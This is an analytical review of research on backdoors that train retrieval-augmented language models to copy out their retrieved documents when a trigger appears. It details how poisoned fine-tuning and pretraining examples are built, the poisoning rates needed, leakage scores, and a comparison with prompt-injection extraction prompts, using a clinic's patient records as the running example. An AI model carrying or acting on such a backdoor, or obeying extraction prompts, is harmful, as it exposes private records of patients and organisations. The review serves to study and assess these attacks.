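# Backdoors That Make Language Models Leak Retrieved Documents

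## Retrieval systems, backdoors and how a leak is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that were not part of its training data. When a query arrives, the system fetches relevant documents from a stored collection and gives them to the model with the query. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, using Wikipedia split into 21 million passages as the collection. Hospitals and companies have since connected such systems to their own files, which creates a privacy problem.

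A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger, such as containing a particular word or phrase. A fairly simple attack on a retrieval system is to train its model to copy out the documents just fetched when the trigger is present, and to answer normally otherwise. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on this attack.

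### One query through a clinic's system

A clinic that wants an assistant to answer medical questions from patients and staff first has to build a retrieval database, the stored collection from which the system will fetch text. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, describes how this works. Software cleans the raw files, cuts them into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model, which turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

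Now a patient asks what to do about a missed dose of a blood thinner. The same embedding model turns the query into a vector. The retriever, the component that selects documents, compares this vector with the stored ones and returns the k closest. "Closest" can mean the smallest angle between vectors (cosine similarity) or the shortest straight-line distance. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) give cosine similarity as an example in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, while Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use straight-line distance in *The Good and The Bad*. k is small. Zeng and colleagues fetch two documents per query by default, and Peng and colleagues fetch three.

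What remains is concatenation. Write s for the system prompt (the operator's instructions), D for the k fetched documents and q for the query. In slightly simplified notation from He and colleagues, the generator, meaning the language model that writes the answer, receives

s ⊕ D ⊕ q

where ⊕ stands for joining texts end to end. This joined text is the context, and the generator produces the answer from it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

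The retriever returns whole chunks, so the context usually holds more than the answer needs. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of corporate emails, in which a user asks for the dates of a golf tournament. The retrieved email contains the dates, along with several email addresses, a street address and phone numbers. A normal answer contains only the dates. The basic pipeline also does not check whether the user is entitled to read what the retriever returns. Operators can add such a check, and Bodea and colleagues list access control among the protections proposed in the literature.

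### Where private text can sit

In the clinic's system, private text can be in three places, and the phrase "the model leaking data" doesn't specify which one the data came from.

The generator's weights hold traces of its training data, which Lewis and colleagues call parametric memory. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of that data word for word, so a model that a clinic had trained on patient letters might reproduce those letters. The retrieval database stores the documents themselves outside the model, and the clinic can add or replace entries without retraining anything. The context holds copies of a few of those documents for one answer.

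Bodea and colleagues use a finer division, with five points where a RAG system can leak: the dataset, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the user's prompt and the answer. The dataset and the vector database are both storage, the chunks and the prompt are combined in the context, and the answer is the output.

The risks of leaking retrieval data and training data don't have to rise and fall together. Zeng and colleagues tested the two separately. They extracted a good deal from the retrieval database, but also found that attaching retrieval made the model much less likely to output memorised training data.

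### A rule in the weights, the text in the context

A model with the backdoor that leaks retrieved documents has learned to output the documents that precede the query whenever the query contains the trigger. The leaked text comes from the context, so the weights don't need to contain any private text.

Attackers teach the model the rule with poisoned examples, which are training examples made to plant a backdoor. In the construction that Peng and colleagues use, each poisoned input contains stand-in documents, a question and the trigger, and the target output is the stand-in documents. The attacker can sample these documents from any collection or have a language model write them, and they need have nothing to do with the clinic. The rest of the training data consists of ordinary examples with ordinary answers, which keep the model useful and keep the backdoor inactive when the trigger is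 absent. If training works as intended, the model responds to the input s ⊕ D ⊕ q with a normal answer when q has no trigger, and with D when q contains the trigger.

So a backdoor planted in January can leak a letter that the clinic files in June. The attacker doesn't need to have seen the letter or known that it would exist. Scrubbing patient data from the training set doesn't prevent the leak, because the letter was never in that set.

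*Memory backdoors* have a similar name, but they leak private text stored in the model's weights rather than in a retrieval database. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a training procedure that ties each training sample to an index number, so that the trigger plus a number makes the model output that sample. An attacker can collect the whole chosen set by going through the numbers in order. Training determines what can leak, so disconnecting the retrieval database would not stop the leak.

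*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) distinguishes token-level triggers, which are specific words or character sequences that may look out of place, from semantic triggers, which blend in with legitimate input. In a RAG system, the trigger is part of the query, so the retriever processes it too and could return the wrong documents. Chen and colleagues tested this on three datasets by comparing queries with and without their trigger. The trigger barely changed the query vectors (mean similarity above 0.998), and between 80.5% and 86.4% of queries retrieved exactly the same three documents. In most of the other cases, one document changed. However, their trigger carried little meaning, and one that reads like ordinary wording might disturb retrieval more.

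### Who has to do what

A leak of this kind needs a supplier, an operator and someone who sends the trigger.

Suppliers can have different amounts of control over the model. Peng and colleagues assume a supplier who slips a small amount of poisoned data into the set used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task) but has no control over the training itself. Chen and colleagues assume a more powerful supplier, who trains the generator and publishes it on a model-sharing platform, or who sells customised fine-tuning. The supplied part can also be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a base model. Chen and colleagues point out that IBM already publishes adapters made for RAG, so this supply channel exists, but that is not evidence that anyone has abused it.

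The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. A data contributor can only achieve a low rate, and Peng and colleagues use 5% by default. A model supplier can choose any rate, and Chen and colleagues use 40% by default. Results at 40% are therefore weak evidence of what someone who only contributes data could do.

The attack works only if the operator, here the clinic, picks the compromised component and connects it to private documents. The attacker doesn't know or control the retriever or the database in either study; the clinic supplies both in good faith. Peng and colleagues mostly consider a clinic that takes a model already fine-tuned for medical questions and uses it unchanged, but they also consider one that fine-tunes a model itself on a public medical dataset combined with its own documents. In the second case, the clinic's documents are in the training data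 as well as the database, so they are exposed to ordinary memorisation as well as the backdoor.

Finally, someone has to send a query containing the trigger and read the answer, which requires no other technical access. Anyone who knows the trigger can do this if the clinic's assistant is open to the public, but a staff-only assistant would require an account. *TrojanRAG* (2024), which places its backdoor on the retrieval side of the system, raises the possibility that ordinary users set off a trigger unwittingly. With a copying backdoor, such a user would see other patients' records. That would be a privacy breach, but the attacker would gain nothing unless they could also see the reply.

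In an experiment, the researchers play all of these roles themselves. A success rate of 95% therefore applies only when an operator has deployed the model and an attacker can query it, and it does not measure how often that happens.

### How prompt injection differs

Prompt injection, an instruction in a query or document that makes an unmodified model misbehave, can extract the same documents without a supplier's involvement. Zeng and colleagues build their queries from two parts, one that steers the retriever towards the wanted documents and one that tells the generator to reproduce its context. The attacker in the work of He and colleagues is an end user who cannot add documents, change the system prompt or modify the model.

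This works only if the model follows the instruction, and unmodified models vary widely in whether they do. The operator can also try to train or instruct the model to refuse. A backdoored model receives no instruction that it could refuse, because training has already taught it to copy the retrieved text when the trigger appears.

The literature uses the word "backdoor" more loosely than this. *Phantom* (2024) uses the term "backdoor attacks" in its full title, but its attack does not modify the generator. It plants a single document that the retriever returns only when the query contains a certain word, and the document carries an instruction to repeat the context. The name has some basis because that word acts as a trigger, but the result is still a prompt injection. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a category of backdoor attacks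 without fine-tuning, which work through malicious instructions and doctored demonstrations in the prompt.

The distinction between a backdoor in the weights and a planted document matters because the remedies differ. If the clinic replaces its generator with a clean one, the backdoor is gone, but a planted document would still be in the database.

### Counting a leak

Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion for a leak. Many also report ROUGE-L, a score of text overlap from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

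Suppose the clinic's database contains this ten-word note:

*The patient stopped taking warfarin in March after a nosebleed.*

And suppose the assistant outputs sixteen words:

*According to the clinic's notes, the patient stopped warfarin in March after one very bad nosebleed.*

Eight words of the note appear in the output in the right order (the, patient, stopped, warfarin, in, March, after, nosebleed). Recall is the share of the original that came out, 8/10 = 0.8. Precision is the share of the output that matches, 8/16 = 0.5. The F-score combines them:

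F = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

If a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 counts as a leak, this output is a leak by recall and F-score but not by precision. Extra text also lowers the F-score. If the assistant reproduced the complete note inside sixty words of text, with no other matches, recall would be 1 but the F-score would be only about 0.29, too low to count as a leak.

The score does not depend on which words match. Replacing "warfarin" with "aspirin" and "March" with "June" in the original note produces a text that still scores 0.8 on all three measures. Its F-score is higher than that of the output above, even though both of the medically interesting facts are wrong.

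ASR criteria differ a good deal between studies:

| Study | What counts as a leak | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | More than 95% overlap in entities (names, dates and the like) with a document; 61% for paraphrases | Queries that leak at least one of the three fetched documents |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | Extraction attempts |
| Zeng and colleagues | At least 20 tokens copied directly, or ROUGE-L above 0.5, reported separately | Prompts, and distinct pieces of text |
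| He and colleagues | Text distance from a document below a set threshold | Distinct documents from the database |

The percentages from these rules cannot be compared directly. Peng and colleagues count a query as one success whether it leaks one document or three, whereas He and colleagues would count each leaked document. Chen and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues as a precedent for the 0.5 rule, but that paper defines success by entity overlap.

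The choice of criterion can change the measured leak rate even when everything else is held fixed. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 prompts to an unmodified seven-billion-parameter Llama model connected to a collection of Enron emails. By the 20-token rule, 54 prompts (22%) produced a leak, compared with 73 (29%) by the ROUGE-L rule.

A criterion can also register leaks where there is no attack. Chen and colleagues applied their rule to three unmodified models answering ordinary programming queries, with code as the retrieved material. It counted 40% to 44% of the answers as successful extractions. Code that does similar things looks similar, so a model can pass the threshold without copying anything. On medical dialogues, the same models scored 0% or 1%. With the backdoor, one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, reached an ASR of 87% on code, a rise of 43 points, and 100% on medical dialogues, a rise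 of 100 points.

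## Fine-tuning experiments that teach a model to copy retrieved documents

Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data of three small open-weight models, which trained all three to copy out retrieved documents when given a trigger. Averaged over four sets of medical questions, the trigger caused a verbatim leak on 82% to 97% of queries, depending on the model. The paper appeared in November 2024 and was revised in March 2025, and Chen and colleagues still used its attack as a baseline in October 2026.

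### What the model trains on

With s, D and q again standing for the system prompt, the documents and the query, a clean training example has an ordinary answer a as its target:

input s ⊕ D ⊕ q, target a

A poisoned example adds the trigger t to the query and has the stand-in documents as its target:

input s ⊕ D ⊕ q ⊕ t, target D

The training procedure itself stays the same. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, set out the general scheme for backdoors of this kind, in which the clean and poisoned examples go into one dataset and training minimises a single loss over the mixture. Chen and colleagues write that loss out for a RAG model. For the plain copying backdoor, it comes to

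L(θ) = Σ_clean −log P_θ(a | s ⊕ D ⊕ q) + Σ_poisoned −log P_θ(D | s ⊕ D ⊕ q ⊕ t)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and P_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to output y after input x. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the targets. Minimizing the clean sum trains the model to keep answering normally, and minimizing the poisoned sum trains it to copy the retrieved documents.

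The model writes D one token at a time, so the loss on a poisoned example splits into one term per token:

−log P_θ(D | x) = −Σⱼ log P_θ(dⱼ | x, d₁, …, dⱼ₋₁)

where x is the whole poisoned input and dⱼ is the j-th token of D. By the time the model has to predict dⱼ, it has already written the tokens before it. Those same tokens also appear in the context, with dⱼ right after them. To bring the loss close to zero, the model only has to find its place in the documents and output the next token.

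Poisoned targets are long, which may partly explain why a 5% share is enough. Suppose a training set has 95 clean examples with 20-token answers and five poisoned examples with 600-token targets. The poisoned examples then supply 3,000 of the 4,900 target tokens, or 61%. Software that averages the loss separately within each small batch gives long targets less weight than their share of tokens suggests.

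The clinic's database does not appear in L(θ), so the attacker never needs to see it. This holds only if the model has learned to copy whatever D it is given, rather than the particular documents in the poisoned examples.

### Copying or reciting

If every poisoned example contained the same documents, the model could reach zero loss either by copying the documents in its context or by reciting one memorised text whenever it saw the trigger. Reciting would be useless to an attacker, who already has that text.

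When each poisoned example uses different documents, copying them gives a lower training loss than relying on the trigger alone. With 500 such examples, a model that ignored everything except the trigger could do no better than give each set of documents a probability of 1/500, for an average loss of ln 500 ≈ 6.2 per example, while a model that copies gets close to zero.

The model can also see the question, so it could bring the training loss to zero by memorising which documents go with each training question. It would then fail on the clinic's database. Because the training loss can't rule this out, the argument that the model learns a general copying rule has to rest on what is easier for models to learn, and on tests with new documents.

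Copying is probably much easier to learn here than the table. Instruction-tuned models can already repeat parts of their context on request, as the prompt-injection results of Zeng and colleagues show, so fine-tuning only has to connect that ability to the trigger. To learn the table, the model would have to store hundreds of documents in its weights, and Peng and colleagues make only five passes over the training data.

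Theoretical work on very small models suggests the same thing. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies sequences in which a marker token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. One solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. But in the training sequences, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first marker always equals the number between the two markers. The answer is therefore always at position (T+1)/2 in an input of length T, and the model can find it by position without looking for the marker. Both solutions are perfect in training, but only the induction head works when the two gaps differ.

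Which solution the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are. Kawata and colleagues measure this with the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ. If all sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, R is about 0.14. They prove that the model learns the general copying mechanism when R is low enough, and that it fails on some new sequences when R is too high. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of possible marker tokens.

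The proof is only an analogy for the backdoor, because it concerns a one-layer transformer trained from scratch, with the identity of the previous token built into its input, and the variety is in spacing rather than content. It does carry over fairly directly in one respect. Stand-in documents differ in length, so a model that learned to copy a fixed stretch of positions would make mistakes on most poisoned examples.

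Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, study a related switch from memorising to generalising in a small transformer on an artificial task. Such models tend to memorise when they train on few different tasks and generalise when they train on many, with a sharp change between the two. Nguyen and Reddy find that the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent, and that a scaling law for memorisation determines where the change happens. Nobody seems to have located such a threshold for stand-in documents, so it is unclear how many different documents an attacker would need.

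The tests on full-sized language models are better evidence than either of these. Peng and colleagues queried a database that they describe as containing 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 medical textbooks and other sources. With that many documents, a model that recited its training documents would almost never match one of the three that the retriever had just fetched. One of their four question sets, drawn from the benchmark MMLU, has no training portion, so they tested it with models fine-tuned on a different set, MedMCQA. ROUGE-L on the MMLU questions was at least 79 out of 100 for all three models. The effect also isn't specific to retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues used only ten system prompts in their poisoned examples, and the resulting model leaked system prompts it had never seen.

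### Three models and four question sets

The generators were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2B. The number before the B is roughly the number of weights in billions. Peng and colleagues used 500 queries from the test portion of each of four question sets, which were MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical questions from MMLU.

| Generator | Average ASR | Average ROUGE-L | Lowest and highest ROUGE-L on a question set |
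|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 78.6 | 30.8 and 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.7% | 92.3 | 91.2 and 93.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 94.1% | 82.1 | 76.8 and 86.7 |

The ROUGE-L scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

Llama's average is misleading because its ASR on PubMedQA was only 30.6%, which means it averaged about 98.6% on the other three sets. Without PubMedQA, Llama would have had the best results of the three models instead of the worst. Peng and colleagues call their attack's performance consistently strong and don't discuss the exception.

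On PubMedQA, Llama seems to have copied properly on about three queries in ten and failed to respond to the trigger on the rest, rather than copying sloppily throughout. On the other three sets, where its ASR was near-perfect, its ROUGE-L averaged 94.5. If its successful answers on PubMedQA were equally complete, they would account for about 29 of the 30.8 points, and the unsuccessful answers would have had almost no overlap with the documents.

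Qwen reached a ROUGE-L of 91.7 on PubMedQA and Gemma 76.8, so the dataset isn't hard to attack in general. Most likely, this one combination of model and training data failed to connect the trigger to copying. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show whether the failure was due to chance or something systematic, such as the form of PubMedQA's questions. The failure also means that an attacker who follows the same procedure can't count on success, although a supplier who controls the training could test the model and try again before releasing it.

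### Other documents, joint training and lower poisoning rates

To check that the result didn't depend on medical documents, Peng and colleagues replaced the database with 100,000 snippets of Wikipedia, each up to 1,000 characters long. Gemma's ASR was 98.2% and its ROUGE-L was 91.9, both slightly better than its averages on medical text. The queries were still medical exam questions from MedQA, so the test shows that the backdoor can copy a different kind of document, but not whether the trigger works as well on a different kind of question.

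Another test covered an operator who fine-tunes a model on both a poisoned public question set and their own documents. Peng and colleagues consider this less common and more expensive than using a supplied model unchanged. The attack success rate averaged 90.85%, so adding the operator's documents did not stop the model from learning the backdoor.

However, ROUGE-L in that test averaged only 67.8, which is 23 points below ASR. In the main experiment, the gap was between 3 and 12 points. The gap is possibly larger here because a query counts as a success if the model outputs just one of the three documents. A model that often copied one document and dropped the others would have a high ASR and a mediocre ROUGE-L. If so, joint training reduced the amount of leaked text by more than the success rate suggests.

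Peng and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, using Llama on MedQA:

| Poisoning rate | 0% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | not applicable | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 56.6% | 55.6% |

The ASR rises with every step, but only from 488 to 497 leaks in 500 queries. The attack was already close to its ceiling at 3%, the lowest rate tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether 1% or 0.1% would have been enough.

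Accuracy varies without a pattern. If Peng and colleagues measured it on the same 500 questions, each figure would have a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the difference between the lowest and highest figures is not much more than chance would produce. They attribute the variation to randomness in training, which seems right. An operator who checked the backdoored model on a standard benchmark would not notice anything wrong.

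Multiple-choice accuracy is a narrow test of normal behaviour, since an assistant in a clinic mostly writes longer answers. Chen and colleagues partly address this in their re-run of the attack by using BERTScore, which measures how close in meaning an answer is to a reference answer, with 1 being a near-perfect match. On medical dialogues without the trigger, the copying backdoor lowered the score by 0.02 for one model and 0.01 for another.

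### Against prompt injection

An attacker who can query the clinic's assistant could also just ask it for the documents. Peng and colleagues therefore compared the backdoor with three extraction prompts from earlier work. They took one from *Phantom*, one from Zeng and colleagues, and one from *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They tried each prompt on the original models and on fine-tuned versions without the backdoor.

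How well the three prompts worked depended mostly on the model. They almost never worked on Gemma, where the ASR was 1% or less. On Llama, the ASR ranged from 9% to 73.2%, depending on the prompt and the question set. The top of that range is well above the 30.6% ASR of Llama's backdoor on PubMedQA, so someone attacking a model like Llama may not need a backdoor.

The abstract of the paper notes that fine-tuning may significantly reduce the success of prompt injection. That is true for Llama, where ROUGE-L fell by an average of 32.81%. For Qwen, the reported average is a fall of 4.88%, but it combines changes in opposite directions:

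| Extraction method on Qwen2.5-7B | Average ROUGE-L before fine-tuning | Average ROUGE-L after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from *Phantom* | 35.2 | 26.9 |
| Prompt from Zeng and colleagues | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Prompt from Qi and colleagues | 52.9 | 47.7 |
| Backdoor | not applicable | 92.3 |

Fine-tuning weakened two of the prompts on all four question sets and strengthened the prompt from Zeng and colleagues on all four. Individual changes ranged from a 32% fall to a 38% rise. An attacker who can try several prompts will keep the one that works best, and on Qwen the best average fell only slightly, from 52.9 before fine-tuning to 50.1 after. Operators therefore can't rely on fine-tuning for medical questions to protect them from extraction prompts.

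The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the backdoor attacker has had access to the training data. A more demanding test would let the prompt attacker optimise a prompt for each model. The three prompts are fixed and fairly simple, so their results are closer to a lower bound on how well prompt injection can work.

### The backdoor also leaks without its trigger

Peng and colleagues then sent the same three prompts, without the trigger, to the backdoored Gemma. On MedMCQA, the original model leaked on 1.0%, 0.2% and 0.4% of queries, while the backdoored model leaked on 19.4%, 16.0% and 18.0%. With the trigger, the backdoored model's ASR on MedMCQA was 97.0%.

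The baseline in this comparison appears to be Gemma before any fine-tuning, since its ROUGE-L scores match those the paper lists for that version. The backdoored model therefore differs from it in both medical fine-tuning and poisoning. But fine-tuning without poison lowered the scores on this question set. For the prompt from *Phantom*, ROUGE-L fell from 8.2 to 1.4, while the backdoored model scored 19.6. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the rise, and the poison may have a larger effect than the published comparison suggests.

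Peng and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples strengthen a general tendency to repeat retrieved text, which then shows up even without the trigger. This explanation fits the training data, which paired ordinary questions with ordinary answers and triggered questions with copied documents. The data included no untriggered requests to repeat the context, so nothing in training determined how the model should respond to them.

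The documents are therefore at greater risk from people who have no connection to the supplier and don't know that a trigger exists. The evidence comes from one small model, Gemma, on one question set, and 16% to 19% is still far below what the trigger achieves. Gemma's rate also started near zero. Llama and Qwen already leaked documents quite often in response to such prompts, and Peng and colleagues did not report the same comparison for them.

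### Paraphrased leaks

A verbatim leak is easy to spot by comparing the answer with the fetched documents, so Peng and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma to reword the documents. The poisoned inputs stayed the same, but each target was a paraphrase of the stand-in documents. The attack success rate averaged 63.6% across the four question sets, about 30 points below the verbatim version, and the average ROUGE-L was 66.4.

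A ROUGE-L of 66 is high for a paraphrase, so the output must have kept much of the original wording. It would pass the threshold of 0.5 (50 on this scale) that other studies use for copied text.

The 63.6% depends heavily on the cutoff for success. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether 100 paraphrases kept the key information. They set the cutoff at 61%, the average share of entities that the approved paraphrases had in common with the originals. A large share of good paraphrases must fall below that average, so the rule counts many real leaks as failures. It may also count as successes some paraphrases that keep the names and numbers but garble what the document says about them, which in a medical record could matter more than a missing entity. Paraphrasing probably loses information compared with copying, but 63.6% is a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

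### A re-run on dialogues, emails and code

All the main results so far come from one research group and from medical questions. Chen and colleagues trained the verbatim backdoor again on newer models and on three kinds of text: conversations between patients and doctors from an online consultation service, corporate emails from Enron, and Python functions from public repositories. They used 2,000 test queries per dataset and counted an attempt as a success if ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5.

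| Generator | Medical dialogues | Emails | Code | Code, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 72% | 90% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94% | 63% | 97% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 100% | 65% | 87% | 40% |

The backdoor clearly works outside the original group's set-up, but the re-run may have used a much higher poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues use 40% by default and give no separate rate for the re-run. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples would have been poisoned, compared with 500 at the original experiment's 5%. The re-run therefore confirms that models from several families can learn the behaviour, but it doesn't confirm that 5% is enough.

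Chen and colleagues trained adapters, while Peng and colleagues used standard fine-tuning. Both used the same learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one. The adapters may therefore have learned less from each example and needed more poisoned data.

Emails leaked least often, with ASRs of 63% to 72%. Length is a plausible reason. Judging by the token counts that Chen and colleagues report for a later test, the email leaks were about twice as long as the medical ones, and a copy that stops early gets a lower ROUGE-L score. The rates are still high, and the emails resemble a real organisation's private files more than the other datasets do.

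The code results look better than the email results, but they include the false positives described earlier (see the last column). The unmodified models score 0% on emails, but their ordinary answers on code have a mean ROUGE-L of 0.41 to 0.46, just under the 0.5 threshold, so small differences between queries push many of them over it. The retriever makes this worse by selecting functions that resemble the one the user wants.

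Whether the backdoor has a larger effect on code or emails depends on how one corrects for the background rate, and the data don't favour either correction. Subtracting the background rate leaves a gain of 46, 54 and 47 percentage points on code, which is less than on emails for all three models. This method puts code at a disadvantage, because a rate that starts at 44% can rise by no more than 56 points. The alternative is to measure what share of the attempts that fail without the backdoor succeed with it. That share is 82%, 95% and 78% on code, which is more than on emails for all three models.

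A higher threshold of around 0.8 would probably separate copied functions from merely similar ones, since the mean ROUGE-L on code with the backdoor active was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.96 for Llama. The problem is more serious for weaker attacks. A plain extraction prompt scored 52% to 67% on code in the same experiments, and much of that may come from functions that were similar but not copied.

### Limits of the set-up

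The generators in these experiments have between two and eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of commercial assistants. It's hard to say which way the results would shift for larger models. Larger models are usually better at reproducing long passages and learning from few examples, which would make the backdoor more effective. They also tend to follow instructions better, which would make prompt injection more effective and the backdoor less necessary.

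Nearly all the documents are public, and the PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia articles, Enron emails and open-source code were probably in the tested models' pretraining data. A model may copy a text more accurately if it has already partly memorized it. I expect this effect to be small, since the same models also copy less familiar text when a user asks them to, but the experiments can't measure it. Testing with newly written records would be easy and would show how much it matters.

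Another untested assumption is that the layout stays the same. Chen and colleagues' formulation uses the same template to join the documents and the query in training and deployment. A real clinic chooses its own template, and its documents may carry different labels or come after the question. If the model has partly learned where a particular layout begins and ends, it could copy too little or too much.

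The experiments don't test whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into someone else's training set, so the success rates apply only if no one finds and removes those examples. A curator who searched for targets that repeat most of their input would quickly find the verbatim examples.

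## Pretraining experiments and whether the backdoor survives later training

A curator can check 10,000 fine-tuning examples, but developers first train a language model on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly web text, which nobody can read in full. An attacker without access to fine-tuning data could therefore publish poisoned text online and hope it ends up in this pretraining data. The attack would need no dishonest supplier, since the developer and the clinic would both be acting in good faith.

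The pretraining attack faces two obstacles that the fine-tuning attack doesn't. The poisoned text is a tiny part of the data, and the developer trains the model further on clean conversations before releasing it. This later stage, called post-training, teaches a model that only continues text to answer questions as an assistant, and it could erase the backdoor.

### A backdoor that repeats the prompt

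Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran what they describe as the first test of whether pretraining poison survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the code and data of OLMo, an open-source language model project. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, came from poisoned documents scattered at random.

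Post-training had two steps, both using clean data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained them on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

One of the four attacks they tried, "context extraction", makes the model repeat its prompt. Each poisoned document is a written-out chat in which the user's message ends with the trigger and the assistant's reply is a copy of the message. With q for the message and t for the trigger, the model learns from

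input q ⊕ t, target q

The attacker doesn't know which format the developer will later use to mark who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues wrote the poisoned chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the one they used in post-training, so the backdoor had to work in a new format as well as survive the extra training.

The backdoor might survive fine-tuning because the clean data never contains the trigger, so the model gets no examples of responding normally to a triggered message. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor, but only indirectly, by changing weights that the triggered behaviour also depends on.

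### Measuring the leak as the best of ten samples

The leakage measure in this experiment is ROUGE-L recall, with the prompt as the original text. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten outputs y₁, …, y₁₀ for each test prompt and kept the highest score:

leakage(q) = maxᵢ LCS(q, yᵢ) / |q|

LCS is the length of the longest shared sequence, and |q| is the length of the prompt. In one example, a post-trained 7B model repeated the whole prompt and then kept writing, but the extra text doesn't lower recall.

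Taking the best of ten samples makes sense for an attacker who can send the same query repeatedly, but it can make an unreliable backdoor look strong. If each sample has a 5% chance of containing the whole prompt and otherwise contains none of it, average leakage is 5% per sample, while the expected best of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the triggered models with clean models that received a handwritten extraction prompt from earlier work. On the 604M model, the backdoor leaked slightly less than the handwritten prompt. On the larger models it leaked more, and its advantage grew with the number of samples.

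All the models saw the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so the larger ones didn't need more poison. As model size increased, the backdoor went from slightly worse than the handwritten prompt to clearly better. This suggests that larger models learned or kept the link to the trigger better. They may also be better at copying, but that would help the handwritten prompt too.

The comparison probably favors the backdoor in one respect, because these models are weak and may follow a handwritten instruction poorly. They were trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and the 7B version averaged 51% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. A commercial model would probably follow the instruction better unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

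### Persistence depends on the behaviour

The jailbreaking backdoor, which is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, was less effective. After post-training, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent rise in unsafe answers when they added the trigger. The poison still had some effect, because triggered models often produced incoherent text where a clean model would have refused.

They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. A jailbroken model has to compose a coherent harmful answer, while a copying model only has to repeat text already in its context. Post-training also included many harmful requests with safe replies, which counteracts a jailbreak more directly than it does copying. Either explanation would make the copying backdoor more durable, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

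A third backdoor, which makes the model output gibberish, clearly survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tried rates below 0.1% only for this attack, their strongest. They tested copying only at 0.1%.

### A replication without post-training

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the context-extraction attack as one of ten experiments in a single pretraining run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data with the copying backdoor and 0.01% with the gibberish backdoor, using a different trigger for each.

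Both worked. The model leaked a much larger share of its prompts with the trigger than without it, while an otherwise equivalent clean model did not react to the trigger. The copying backdoor also worked in a model with 179 million parameters, less than a third the size of the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tried.

Because the experiments shared a training run, one could have affected another. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing model on each experiment's data and measured the outcomes of the other experiments. They found no significant interactions for the poisoning experiment.

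However, the replication evaluated the models straight after pretraining, so it is good evidence that models can learn to copy from 0.1% poison but doesn't show whether the behaviour lasts. It also used the original code to generate the poison, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on how the poisoned chats are written.

### Share of the data or number of documents

The full OLMo dataset is about twenty times larger than the sample that Zhang and colleagues used, so poisoning 0.1% of it would take about 2 billion tokens. They argue that this is feasible because earlier work estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of the OLMo data. That would let an attacker poison about 0.27% of the dataset. Still, editing on that scale would take enormous effort. The attack also gets harder as training sets grow if the attacker needs to poison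 a fixed share of the data.

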